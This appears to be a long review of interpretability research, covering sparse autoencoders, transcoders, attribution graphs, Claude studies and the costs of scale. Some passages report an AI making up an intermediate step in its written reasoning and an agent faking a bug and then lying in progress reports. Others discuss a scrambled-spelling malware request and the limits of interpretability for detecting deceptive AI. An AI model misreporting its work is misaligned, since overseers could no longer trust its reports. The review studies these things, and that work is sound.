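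A larger dictionary reconstructs activations better, and larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. But many features in a large dictionary can die, meaning they stop activating on any text. Without steps to prevent this, up to 90% of features died. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder with the same vectors as the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

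Choosing k, the number of active features, involves a trade-off. On GPT-2 small, features were easiest to describe with short token patterns when the dictionary was large and k was small. A larger k made the effects of deleting a feature more specific and made it more likely that some feature matched a known concept (tested with 61 sets of yes-or-no labels). Both advantages reversed at k = 512, which is close to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At that point, many features are active on a large share of text.

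Reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to these choices. An SAE with k = 1 and an unlimited dictionary could reach zero error by storing every activation as its own feature, but researchers would learn nothing from those features.

### How much of GPT-2 small and GPT-4 the features capture

OpenAI trained a range of SAEs on GPT-2 small and one with 16 million features on GPT-4. To measure what the GPT-4 features missed, Gao and colleagues replaced the model's activations at the chosen layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the remaining layers. The loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

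The same GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the increase in loss from using the reconstruction with the increase from setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting a whole layer of the residual stream to zero does so much damage. If a model's loss were 2.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 2.14 with the reconstruction, the SAE would have recovered 98% of the loss, but an increase of 0.14 can still be the difference between two generations of models.

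For GPT-2 small, the team also deleted one feature at a time at layer 8 and measured how the logits changed at 16 token positions. The effect was as concentrated as an even change to 10–14% of those logits, compared with 60% for deleting single entries of the residual stream. The features therefore have narrower effects than residual stream entries, though 10% of the logits is still thousands of tokens at each position.

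Descriptions of features, like descriptions of neurons, could score highly even when they were too broad. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under OpenAI's 2023 simulation method, a description that covered every "stop" scored highly, although most occurrences of the word did not activate the feature. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether simple token patterns could replace the features. They predicted each feature's activation from such patterns, decoded the predictions and ran the rest of GPT-2 small on the result. This preserved more of the model's performance than pairs of adjacent tokens could explain.

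OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many of the features were still hard to interpret and that some activated with no clear pattern. It estimates that fully mapping a frontier model might require billions or trillions of features.

### Using features to study GPT-2 small's mistakes

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit from May 2026, tested what an SAE adds to the study of a familiar task. The researchers gave GPT-2 small 300 prompts of the kind in which John gives Mary one of eight objects. The model completed 239 correctly and failed on 61. For each prompt, they passed the residual stream entering layer 8 through an SAE with 24,576 features and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens. They then compared the averages on failures and successes.

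After a strict correction for testing so many features, 146 differed significantly between failures and successes. Feature 17,491 differed most, averaging 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, refers to cryptographic keys. The feature was active almost only when the object in the prompt was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts, but on only 19 of the other 255.

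This suggests that the model confuses door keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts its choice of name. The researchers tested the idea by removing the feature's contribution at every token. The number of correct answers on the 45 prompts fell from three to two, so the feature alone was not causing the failures. However, nine other features had nearly the same association with failure, and the test left them in place.

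They also repeated the audit with five random sets of prompts. The failure rate with "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five sets. The leading features were almost tied, so small changes in the prompts could reorder them.

A further test was whether features predict failure better than the activations they come from. The researchers trained simple classifiers and measured the probability that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, where guessing gives 0.5:

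| Information given to the classifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| The 100 features most associated with failure | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The original 768 numbers | 0.929 |

The features added human-readable names but no predictive power. The classifiers mostly detected the word "keys". Without the 45 prompts containing that word, only five features differed significantly between failures and successes.

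The scoring may explain part of the effect. An answer counted as correct only if the first word GPT-2 wrote was the right name, so a natural continuation like "gave the keys to the" would count as a failure even if the model never confused the two people. Wang and colleagues compared only the logits of the two names and found far fewer errors.

### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes what the layer wrote, but not which input made it do so. A transcoder is a sparse replacement for the layer that predicts its output y from its input x:

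ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖². Like a neuron, a transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector, but there are many more features than neurons, and only a few features are active at each token.

Nobody can check whether an SAE or a transcoder has found the right features in GPT-2, because nobody knows what the right features are. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) introduces a small language model in which this can be checked. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and a TopK step keeps only eight of them active at each token. The layer's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure that both methods assume.

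They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct k. For each neuron, they looked for the feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder scored higher even though its task is harder, since its input is not the vector it has to produce. But it has to produce the right output for each input, which leaves less room for directions that merely make reconstruction easy. The result is a reason for caution about SAEs in particular, because conditions in a real model are much less favourable.

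### Attribution graphs

With a transcoder for every MLP layer, researchers can trace one output of a model back through its features. The result is an attribution graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, credit the full method to work by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues in 2025. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record which transcoder features are active at each token. Add the difference between each transcoder's output and the real MLP's output as an error term, so that the final logits stay the same.
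2. Hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their values from this run. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and embeddings.
3. Calculate each contribution. If an earlier feature has an activation of 4, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.5 with a later feature's input vector, it contributes 2 to the later feature.
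4. Start from the logit of interest, work backwards and discard the features with little influence on it.

For the prompt "The capital of France is", such a graph might connect a "France" feature and a "capital" feature to a feature that raises the logit of " Paris". The calculation is similar to direct logit attribution, but it also counts effects that pass through later MLP layers.

The graph applies to only one prompt. It does not explain why a head attended to " France", because the method holds attention fixed. The error terms have no interpretation, so a graph explains little if most of the influence runs through them. Researchers still need to test the graph's connections by intervening on the original model.

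### Whether the features belong to the model

#### Different training runs

If SAEs uncover a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They used an algorithm that paired features across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

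Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine training runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features still had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. So a researcher who finds no feature for a concept cannot conclude that the model does not represent it.

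Some dictionaries vary less between runs. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and ReLU, found that different runs shared more than 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with the older loss than with TopK. Longer training increased the agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Features that every run finds can still be wrong. In the toy example above, every run could learn a "Paris" feature even if the model used "France" and "capital city".

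#### Networks that have learned nothing

Models with random weights pose a stronger challenge. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described a sample of features from each, then used each description to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a text marked where the feature was active.

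The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially with larger models. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and the feature is easy to describe. Giving every occurrence of a word a new random embedding lowered the scores almost to chance.

Heap and colleagues did find that later-layer features in trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while those in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The gap in description scores between trained and random models was also wider in the smallest models, which are closest in size to GPT-2 small. The study therefore shows that a high average score is not good evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. It does not cast doubt on every feature, and running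 the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model is an easy check.

#### Simple probes, and what defenders reply

Some researchers hoped that features would make better detectors than probes. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that, in a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE features did no better than logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. The audit of GPT-2 small found the same on its single task. This is unsurprising because an SAE computes its features from the activations and cannot add information to them. It could help only by making that information easier to use, and a probe trained on labelled examples can already find the useful direction.

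Defenders have mostly responded by claiming less. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating features as a useful way to divide up activation space, without assuming that they are the ones the model "truly" uses. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), recommend a narrower use in their paper *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. Researchers can train a probe to detect a concept they already have in mind, but a probe cannot be used to discover new ones.

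The audit modestly supports this reply. The researchers had not planned to study the word "keys", and the top feature led them to it. But counting failures for each of the eight objects would have revealed the same thing. SAEs should be more useful when there are too many possible causes to list, and defenders need to demonstrate such a case.

Defenders can also point to a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to single input tokens as many features of text do.

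### Comparing features with ordinary neurons

The case for learned dictionaries also depends on their features being better than neurons. Geva and colleagues describe MLP neurons as key-value memories, which suggests comparing neurons directly with learned features. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Ye and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison, keeping only strongly active neurons, and found that these neurons could match learned dictionaries on standard tests.

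In an October 2026 study, Shabalin and Piotrowski investigated what transcoders find that neurons lack. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and treated the two poles of each gated neuron separately. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both closely matched those of one neuron pole, with cosine similarities above about 0.6 or 0.7.

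In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. In the Gemma 3 models, their share of activations rose from 58% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Much of what these transcoders extracted was therefore already present in single neurons. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

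#### Evidence that neuron features matter most

The pair also tested whether transcoders compute their outputs in the same way as the MLP. They compared how each one's output changes when its input changes slightly, and scored the agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. A whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. Many of those other features had also moved little from their random starting directions during training, at least in TopK transcoders.

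Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders from different starting weights and claim that only neuron features recur reliably. Their own numbers support this for small dictionaries but not for large ones:

| Features in each transcoder | Features that recurred | Neuron features among them |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 (62%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

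In the largest dictionary, about 11,500 features, only about 1% of the total, recurred without matching a neuron. These could be real features that run across several neurons, the kind dictionaries are supposed to find.

Neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than a transcoder did when the researchers kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B and applied one learned correction matrix to the layer's output. Without the correction, the predictions were much worse. The comparison may favour neurons because the researchers trained the correction partly on the model's predictions, whereas transcoders normally train only on reconstruction.

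#### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders remained better at reconstructing the MLP's output and at finding very specific features. In a test of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself in 75.6% of cases, while the best-matching neuron did so in almost none. Attribution graphs made from Google's transcoders for Gemma also had less influence running through error terms than graphs made from neurons.

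A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active. Transcoder features combined two to four neurons each and isolated the colour. This suggests that dictionaries can separate some meanings that neurons mix, although it is unclear how far the model itself uses the combined features.

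None of these tests included GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated. Still, they are a good reason to compare any GPT-2 dictionary with the model's strongest neurons before treating the dictionary's features as a discovery.

### Splitting weights instead of activations

SAEs and transcoders only approximate the activations, so both leave an error. Another approach is to divide the model's weights into parts that add up exactly to the original. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this for single neurons in image models.

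DUNE first collects the image regions that most activate a neuron. For each region, it multiplies every incoming weight by the activation it acts on, which shows where the neuron's input came from. It then groups regions with similar patterns. A neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans might have three groups, because different earlier units activate it in each case.

Finally, DUNE replaces the neuron with one subunit per group and divides the incoming weights among them. If a weight of 0.6 matters mainly for oceans, the ocean subunit gets all of it. If a weight of 0.3 is not clearly tied to one group, DUNE splits it into three weights of 0.1. The subunits' inputs add up to the neuron's original input, so the network's output does not change.

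Bağcı and colleagues report that the subunits were at least as easy to interpret as features from the best competing methods. The subunits add up exactly, which is an advantage over SAEs because it leaves no error term that could contain unexplained behaviour. But any way of dividing the weights would add up exactly, so this is not evidence that the subunits are the right ones. The groups also depend on which images the researchers collect, so DUNE can miss a rare meaning, just as a list of top examples can. The team tested the decomposition only on vision networks, and it would need separate testing on GPT-2.

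### Training models to be sparse

A more radical option is to train a new model whose parts are easier to understand. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described one way to do this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They force most weights to zero during training, so each part of the model connects to few others. Korznikov and colleagues credit this approach with producing compact circuits that people can inspect. Such a model would probably be less capable than a standard model of the same size, because it has fewer nonzero weights to store what it learns.

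Korznikov and colleagues' model, from October 2026, limits the number of active neurons but does not restrict the weights. It has five layers and was trained on short children's stories. A language model described 100 random neurons, then used each description to predict which new passages would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The figure for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons was only 66.7%, so the improvement came mainly from limiting how many neurons were active.

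Circuits were also small. The model gives "eat" a probability of 98% after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Keeping only 11 MLP neurons preserved 95% of that probability. Fifty neurons or fewer were enough in 14 of 15 further prompts, and the median circuit had 12.

The team then trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which has 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer mixed about 150 of the original ones. One of them combined neurons that helped predict body parts, verbs and expressions of time. As in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, compression produced polysemantic neurons, this time from features that a model had learned from real text.

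To estimate the cost of sparsity, the team trained 35 models with different numbers of total and active neurons, and fitted a formula to their losses:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

Here M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and making the layer about 2.3 times as wide offsets this. To match the loss of an ordinary model, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer (8,192 instead of 1,024).

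Nobody has shown that the same ratio holds for GPT-2 small. If it did, each layer would need 24,576 neurons instead of 3,072, and the MLPs would grow from 57 million parameters to about 450 million. The model's neurons mostly represent simple things, such as loud noises or the moral at the end of a story, and Korznikov and colleagues caution that abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size.

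## Why detailed explanation lags behind the most used models

GPT-2 is the best explained language model, but few people outside research use it. Anyone can rerun the analyses of the name and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, download feature dictionaries for its layers, or look up a description of any of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Outsiders have almost nothing comparable for the leading commercial models. Exceptions such as OpenAI's sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 and Anthropic's studies of Claude come from the companies that own the models.

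One test of a detailed explanation is whether someone outside the company that built a model can name the parts that produce a behaviour, switch them off, and see the behaviour change. Researchers have done this for a handful of GPT-2's behaviours, but outsiders cannot do it for any behaviour of a closed model.

More time may not be enough for detailed explanations to catch up with the most used models. Researchers described the name circuit three years after OpenAI released GPT-2's full weights. Companies now replace their leading models within months, so an explanation that took three years would describe a model that few people still used.

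### What outsiders cannot do with a closed model

Customers send text to a closed model and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few candidate tokens. They cannot attach hooks to its internals, so they cannot record or patch activations, or train a dictionary on them. They can only vary the prompt and compare the answers. Because different mechanisms can produce the same answer, this may not reveal how the model works.

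In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), working inside Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their attribution graph contained two routes to the answer. One first identified the state as Texas, and the other was a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. Using access to the model's internals that customers don't have, the team suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento", which showed that the Texas step affected the answer.

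Outsiders who want to examine such results depend on the company. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) on a later Anthropic study, is based on several rounds of exchanges with one of the company's researchers. Anthropic was still revising the study at the time, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduced a small example of the study's method on an open model. This tests whether the method works on another model, but not whether Anthropic's claims about Claude are correct.

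### How much Anthropic explained with full access

Anthropic's researchers can record anything in Claude, so their results indicate how much of the lag would remain if everyone had access. Lindsey and colleagues built their attribution graphs from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

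The team's rough estimate is that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the figure doesn't measure how much of Claude they understand. Their published examples are successes, and they caution that even these cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model.

#### Where circuit tracing fails

A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes the method's failures. One cause is that the graphs hold attention fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Claude chooses option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The method also cannot explain why a model that has read "Aunt Sally" writes "Sally" after the next "Aunt". Earlier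 researchers had explained this behaviour in very small models by studying induction heads, so the newer method does worse than the older one on such prompts.

Other failures come from the dictionary of features:

- When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace why Claude refused.
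- The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, because the dictionary had split the concept into narrower pieces.
- Claude has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default until a familiar name suppresses them. A graph normally shows only active features, so it omits the suppressed ones that matter here.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well transcoders can replace the MLPs in an 18-layer research model. When their largest transcoder replaced all of them, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test was hard because it excluded tokens the model predicted with high confidence. They then changed individual features and compared the effects in the transcoder version and the real model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences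 grew over further layers, so a long chain of features in a graph is less trustworthy than a single link.

Lack of access did not cause any of these problems, and most of them could also arise in GPT-2.

#### Reading words from Claude's middle layers

Anthropic's next major study of this kind, from July 2026, used a much cheaper method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens:

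lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

This is the logit lens with an added matrix, J_ℓ, which describes how a small change to the residual stream vector h_ℓ changes the final residual stream at the same token and later ones, averaged over token positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging picks out what the model tends to be ready to output across many contexts. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the final output, often showed the answer early in the team's tests.

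In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 silently. The J-lens gave "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", although none of these words appeared in the copied sentence.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that usually no more than 25 of the lens's word directions were strongly active at once. Together, these accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. The paper compares them to the small part of brain activity that a person can describe and use deliberately, such as a plan to go shopping.

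This small part strongly affects what Claude can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of its representation of the item with the matching part for another item, rescaling all replacements to the same size. Swapping the part made of word directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, put the new item among Claude's top five candidates in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

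The lens's output is mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers, and it can show only concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Well-practised computations can also bypass the lens's directions. For these reasons, the workspace researchers do not claim that reading these directions is enough to monitor a model for dangerous plans. Compute is not the obstacle, since a reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer and the lens needs no training.

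### Scale, and open models with a trillion parameters

Unlike Claude's internals, those of very large open-weight models are available to everyone. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. So far, researchers have not built a collection of circuits, neuron descriptions and dictionaries for these models like the one for GPT-2. Outside researchers have mostly studied much smaller models. The inneratom-ai group's deletion test, for example, only included models with up to 35 billion parameters.

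Part of the reason is that larger models need more hardware. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, but Kimi K2's weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so holding them requires at least 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

This table compares neuron counts calculated from the models' published designs. The costs are based on an assumed 10,000 tokens to write and test each description, at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

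| Model | Layers | Neurons | Neurons that run for each token | Cost of describing every neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 36,864 | 36,864 | $370 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 307,200 | 307,200 | $3,100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 458,752 | 458,752 | $4,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 61 | 47.3 million | 1.1 million | $470,000 |

Describing the two poles of each gated neuron separately would double the costs for Llama and Kimi K2. The actual costs depend on the describer and how thoroughly it tests each description, but they grow in proportion to the number of neurons.

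The computation needed to collect example texts grows faster. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion parameters for each token, roughly 260 times as many as GPT-2 small, and the computation per token grows by about the same factor. Most of its neurons are in experts that each run on only about 2% of tokens, because the router picks 8 of 384 experts in each layer. Collecting as many examples for each of these neurons as for one in GPT-2 small therefore takes about 48 times as much text. In total, the recording step takes about 12,000 times as much computation.

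The number of possible connections between a model's components grows faster than the number of components. Kimi K2 has 3,904 attention heads, 27 times as many as GPT-2 small's 144, and more than 700 times as many pairs of heads. Methods that test connections one at a time, such as ACDC, quickly become impractical as models grow.

Dictionaries also take a lot of computing time to train, and each new model needs a new one. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. The time rises 18-fold partly because the larger run has 2.5 times as many features and uses three times as much text. Their largest run on Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion tokens. Scaling up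 from the larger Gemma run puts it at about 120,000 H100 hours, or $370,000 at $3 an hour, but this is only a rough estimate because Anthropic has not published Haiku's size.

Many university groups cannot afford such sums, but they are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. Scale therefore helps explain why outsiders have done little with the largest open models. It is a weaker explanation for the gaps in Anthropic's understanding of Claude, except where the work takes researchers' time. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get an overall picture from one graph, which covers a single prompt.

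### Design changes since GPT-2

Many newer models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that complicate the standard methods. Companies rarely publish the designs of their closed models, so outsiders cannot be sure which of these differences a particular model has.

#### Gated MLPs

A GPT-2 neuron's activation depends on one dot product, so researchers can split it into contributions from earlier components fairly easily. A gated neuron multiplies two factors. If the gate is 2.86 and the other factor is 2, the activation is about 5.7. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole activation, so each seems to contribute all 5.7, and the two contributions add up to twice the total. Researchers can hold the gate fixed and split only the other factor, but they then have to explain the gate separately, as they do with attention.

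#### Rotary positions

GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so a researcher can read or replace that vector. Many newer models instead rotate pairs of entries in the queries and keys by an angle that grows with the token's position:

score = (R_i q_i) · (R_j k_j)

R_i is the rotation for position i, q_i is the query at that position, and k_j is the key at position j. For fixed q and k, the score depends only on the distance between the two positions. For example, if a pair of entries turns by one radian per token and the query and key are both (1, 0), their product is 1 at the same position, 0.54 one token apart and −0.99 three tokens apart. In GPT-2, one fixed matrix per head determines how strongly any two residual stream vectors match. Rotary positions give each head a different matrix for every distance, which makes the head harder to understand from its weights alone.

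#### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts model, an intervention can change which neurons run. Suppose the router is choosing between two experts with scores of 0.51 and 0.49. Patching an earlier activation might reverse the scores, so that a different set of neurons runs. The output then jumps, and attribution patching misses the jump because it estimates effects from the gradient before the change. Average activations also become ambiguous, since a researcher has to decide whether to count the tokens for which an expert did not run.

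#### Reasoning traces

The circuits found in GPT-2 explain how it predicts a single token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the ones after it. A graph for the final token can show that the model copied the answer from an earlier line, but explaining that line takes another graph. Gradients do not pass through the random choice of a token, so researchers have to edit the reasoning trace and rerun the model many times. They also have more data to analyze. GPT-2 small produces at most 38 million neuron activations for a full prompt of 1,024 tokens, while a 50,000-token trace from a model the size of Kimi K2 would produce 56 billion.

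A model's written reasoning is a useful record, but it can mislead. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues studied, Claude worked backwards from a target answer, made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, and wrote that value down as if it were an ordinary step in the calculation.

These changes probably delay explanation more than they prevent it. Choi and colleagues described all the gated neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions on a mixture-of-experts model. The failures Ameisen and colleagues report come mainly from attention and imperfect dictionaries, not from these newer designs.

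### No agreed test for a finished explanation

Even GPT-2 is mostly unexplained. Its best-known circuits cover narrow tasks, such as choosing between two names, and most of the 2023 descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored poorly. Researchers cannot yet fully explain a model with 124 million parameters, so better access to a larger one will not be enough to explain it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews explanation methods and concludes that these methods are still far from accounting for everything the models do.

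Researchers also have not agreed on what would count as success. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. These are very different standards. Researchers used the name circuit to predict correctly that a second mention of Mary would cause errors, but it cannot be used to predict the model's behaviour on most other prompts. A ROME edit can achieve a practical goal even if the edited layer never held the fact.

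Ameisen and colleagues set a higher standard, which requires interpretable parts joined by interpretable connections that hold for every input. Their own graphs do not meet it, because each applies to only one prompt. Researchers also disagree about what the parts should be. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units because each can mix several roles, while recent work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues defends neurons.

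Mistakes in feature labels can go unnoticed without a complete test. Ameisen and colleagues had a rare chance to check their labels for addition, because they could run Claude on every sum in a limited range. They found numerous errors. For example, they had labelled one feature as responding to results ending in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can run Claude on every possible sentence about a topic such as harmful requests, so labels for features related to such topics are probably less reliable.

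### The dispute over research strategy

#### Speeding up the field

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for faster progress in interpretability. *The Urgency of Interpretability* argues that nobody can stop AI's progress but that people can influence the order in which developments arrive. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027, according to Gülen's *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (2025). He pointed to early breakthroughs in tracing how models reach their answers, but acknowledged that much more research was needed.

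The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites Amodei's estimate that it will take 5 to 10 years to reliably understand models' internals, and contrasts this with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. These timelines do not necessarily conflict, because someone might detect a problem in a model without understanding the rest of it. The gap between what models can do and what researchers can explain is the evidence for urgency, but it does not show that more money or staff would produce results in time.

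#### Full reverse engineering

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues for aiming at models that people can understand, debug and edit as engineers do with software. It gives several reasons to think this is possible. Researchers can measure and change anything in a neural network, which biologists cannot do with a brain. AI agents can take over much of the tedious work. The field is also tiny, with a best guess of fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025. Goodfire also cites structure that researchers have already found, such as the tree of life in the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

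These examples show that some, but not necessarily all, of what models learn has a clear structure. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has an interest in the answer, concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people could eventually explain.

A stronger argument for this approach is that people cannot test for mechanisms they have not imagined. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, a method from signal processing, which researchers recognised only after examining the model's internals. Lindsey and colleagues also report finding mechanisms in Claude that they would not have guessed, although they did not write down their guesses beforehand.

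#### Practical goals

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to explain whole networks to working on practical problems where it can measure progress. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* similarly argues for treating interpretability as one safeguard among several, alongside methods such as staging situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. It also objects to judging those methods more harshly than interpretability, which has serious flaws of its own.

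The weak results of sparse autoencoders against simple probes, and of all three tools in Karvonen and colleagues' prediction test, support this position.

The workspace study also shows that a partial explanation can be useful. The researchers stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and asked it to reflect on questions such as what the most honest next step would be. They trained it on answers based on ethical principles, but not on how to finish the tasks. They then tested it on conversations in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 for a full admission to 1 for an explicit lie, training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting the ethics-related word directions that had become more active after training raised the score to 0.22, while the same deletion left the original model at 0.25. In a second test of deception,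 deleting such directions reversed only part of the improvement. The researchers had read only a small part of the model's activations, but this was enough to suggest a training method and help explain why it worked.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the aim is to find problems or to rule them out. Researchers who can interpret only a tenth of a model's activations can still catch a dangerous plan if it appears in that tenth. Ruling out such plans requires a far more complete explanation, and Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing with their current methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Amodei's goal of detecting most problems lies between the two aims, and it is hard to check whether it has been met because nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model. Researchers can measure the detection rate for problems they plant in a model, but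 these may be easier to find than problems that arise in ordinary training.

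## What the release of weights and activations changed

OpenAI at first declined to publish GPT-2's weights but later released them, which lets anyone study the model's internals. Anyone with the weights can run a text through the model and record its activations, so OpenAI did not have to publish those.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company released the smallest version and a technical paper, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit how many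 did so at first and leave time for discussion.

In May, OpenAI decided to release the larger versions one at a time and assess the effects after each release:

| Date in 2019 | Version | Parameters | Published around the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Small | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | Medium | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, and part of the training data |
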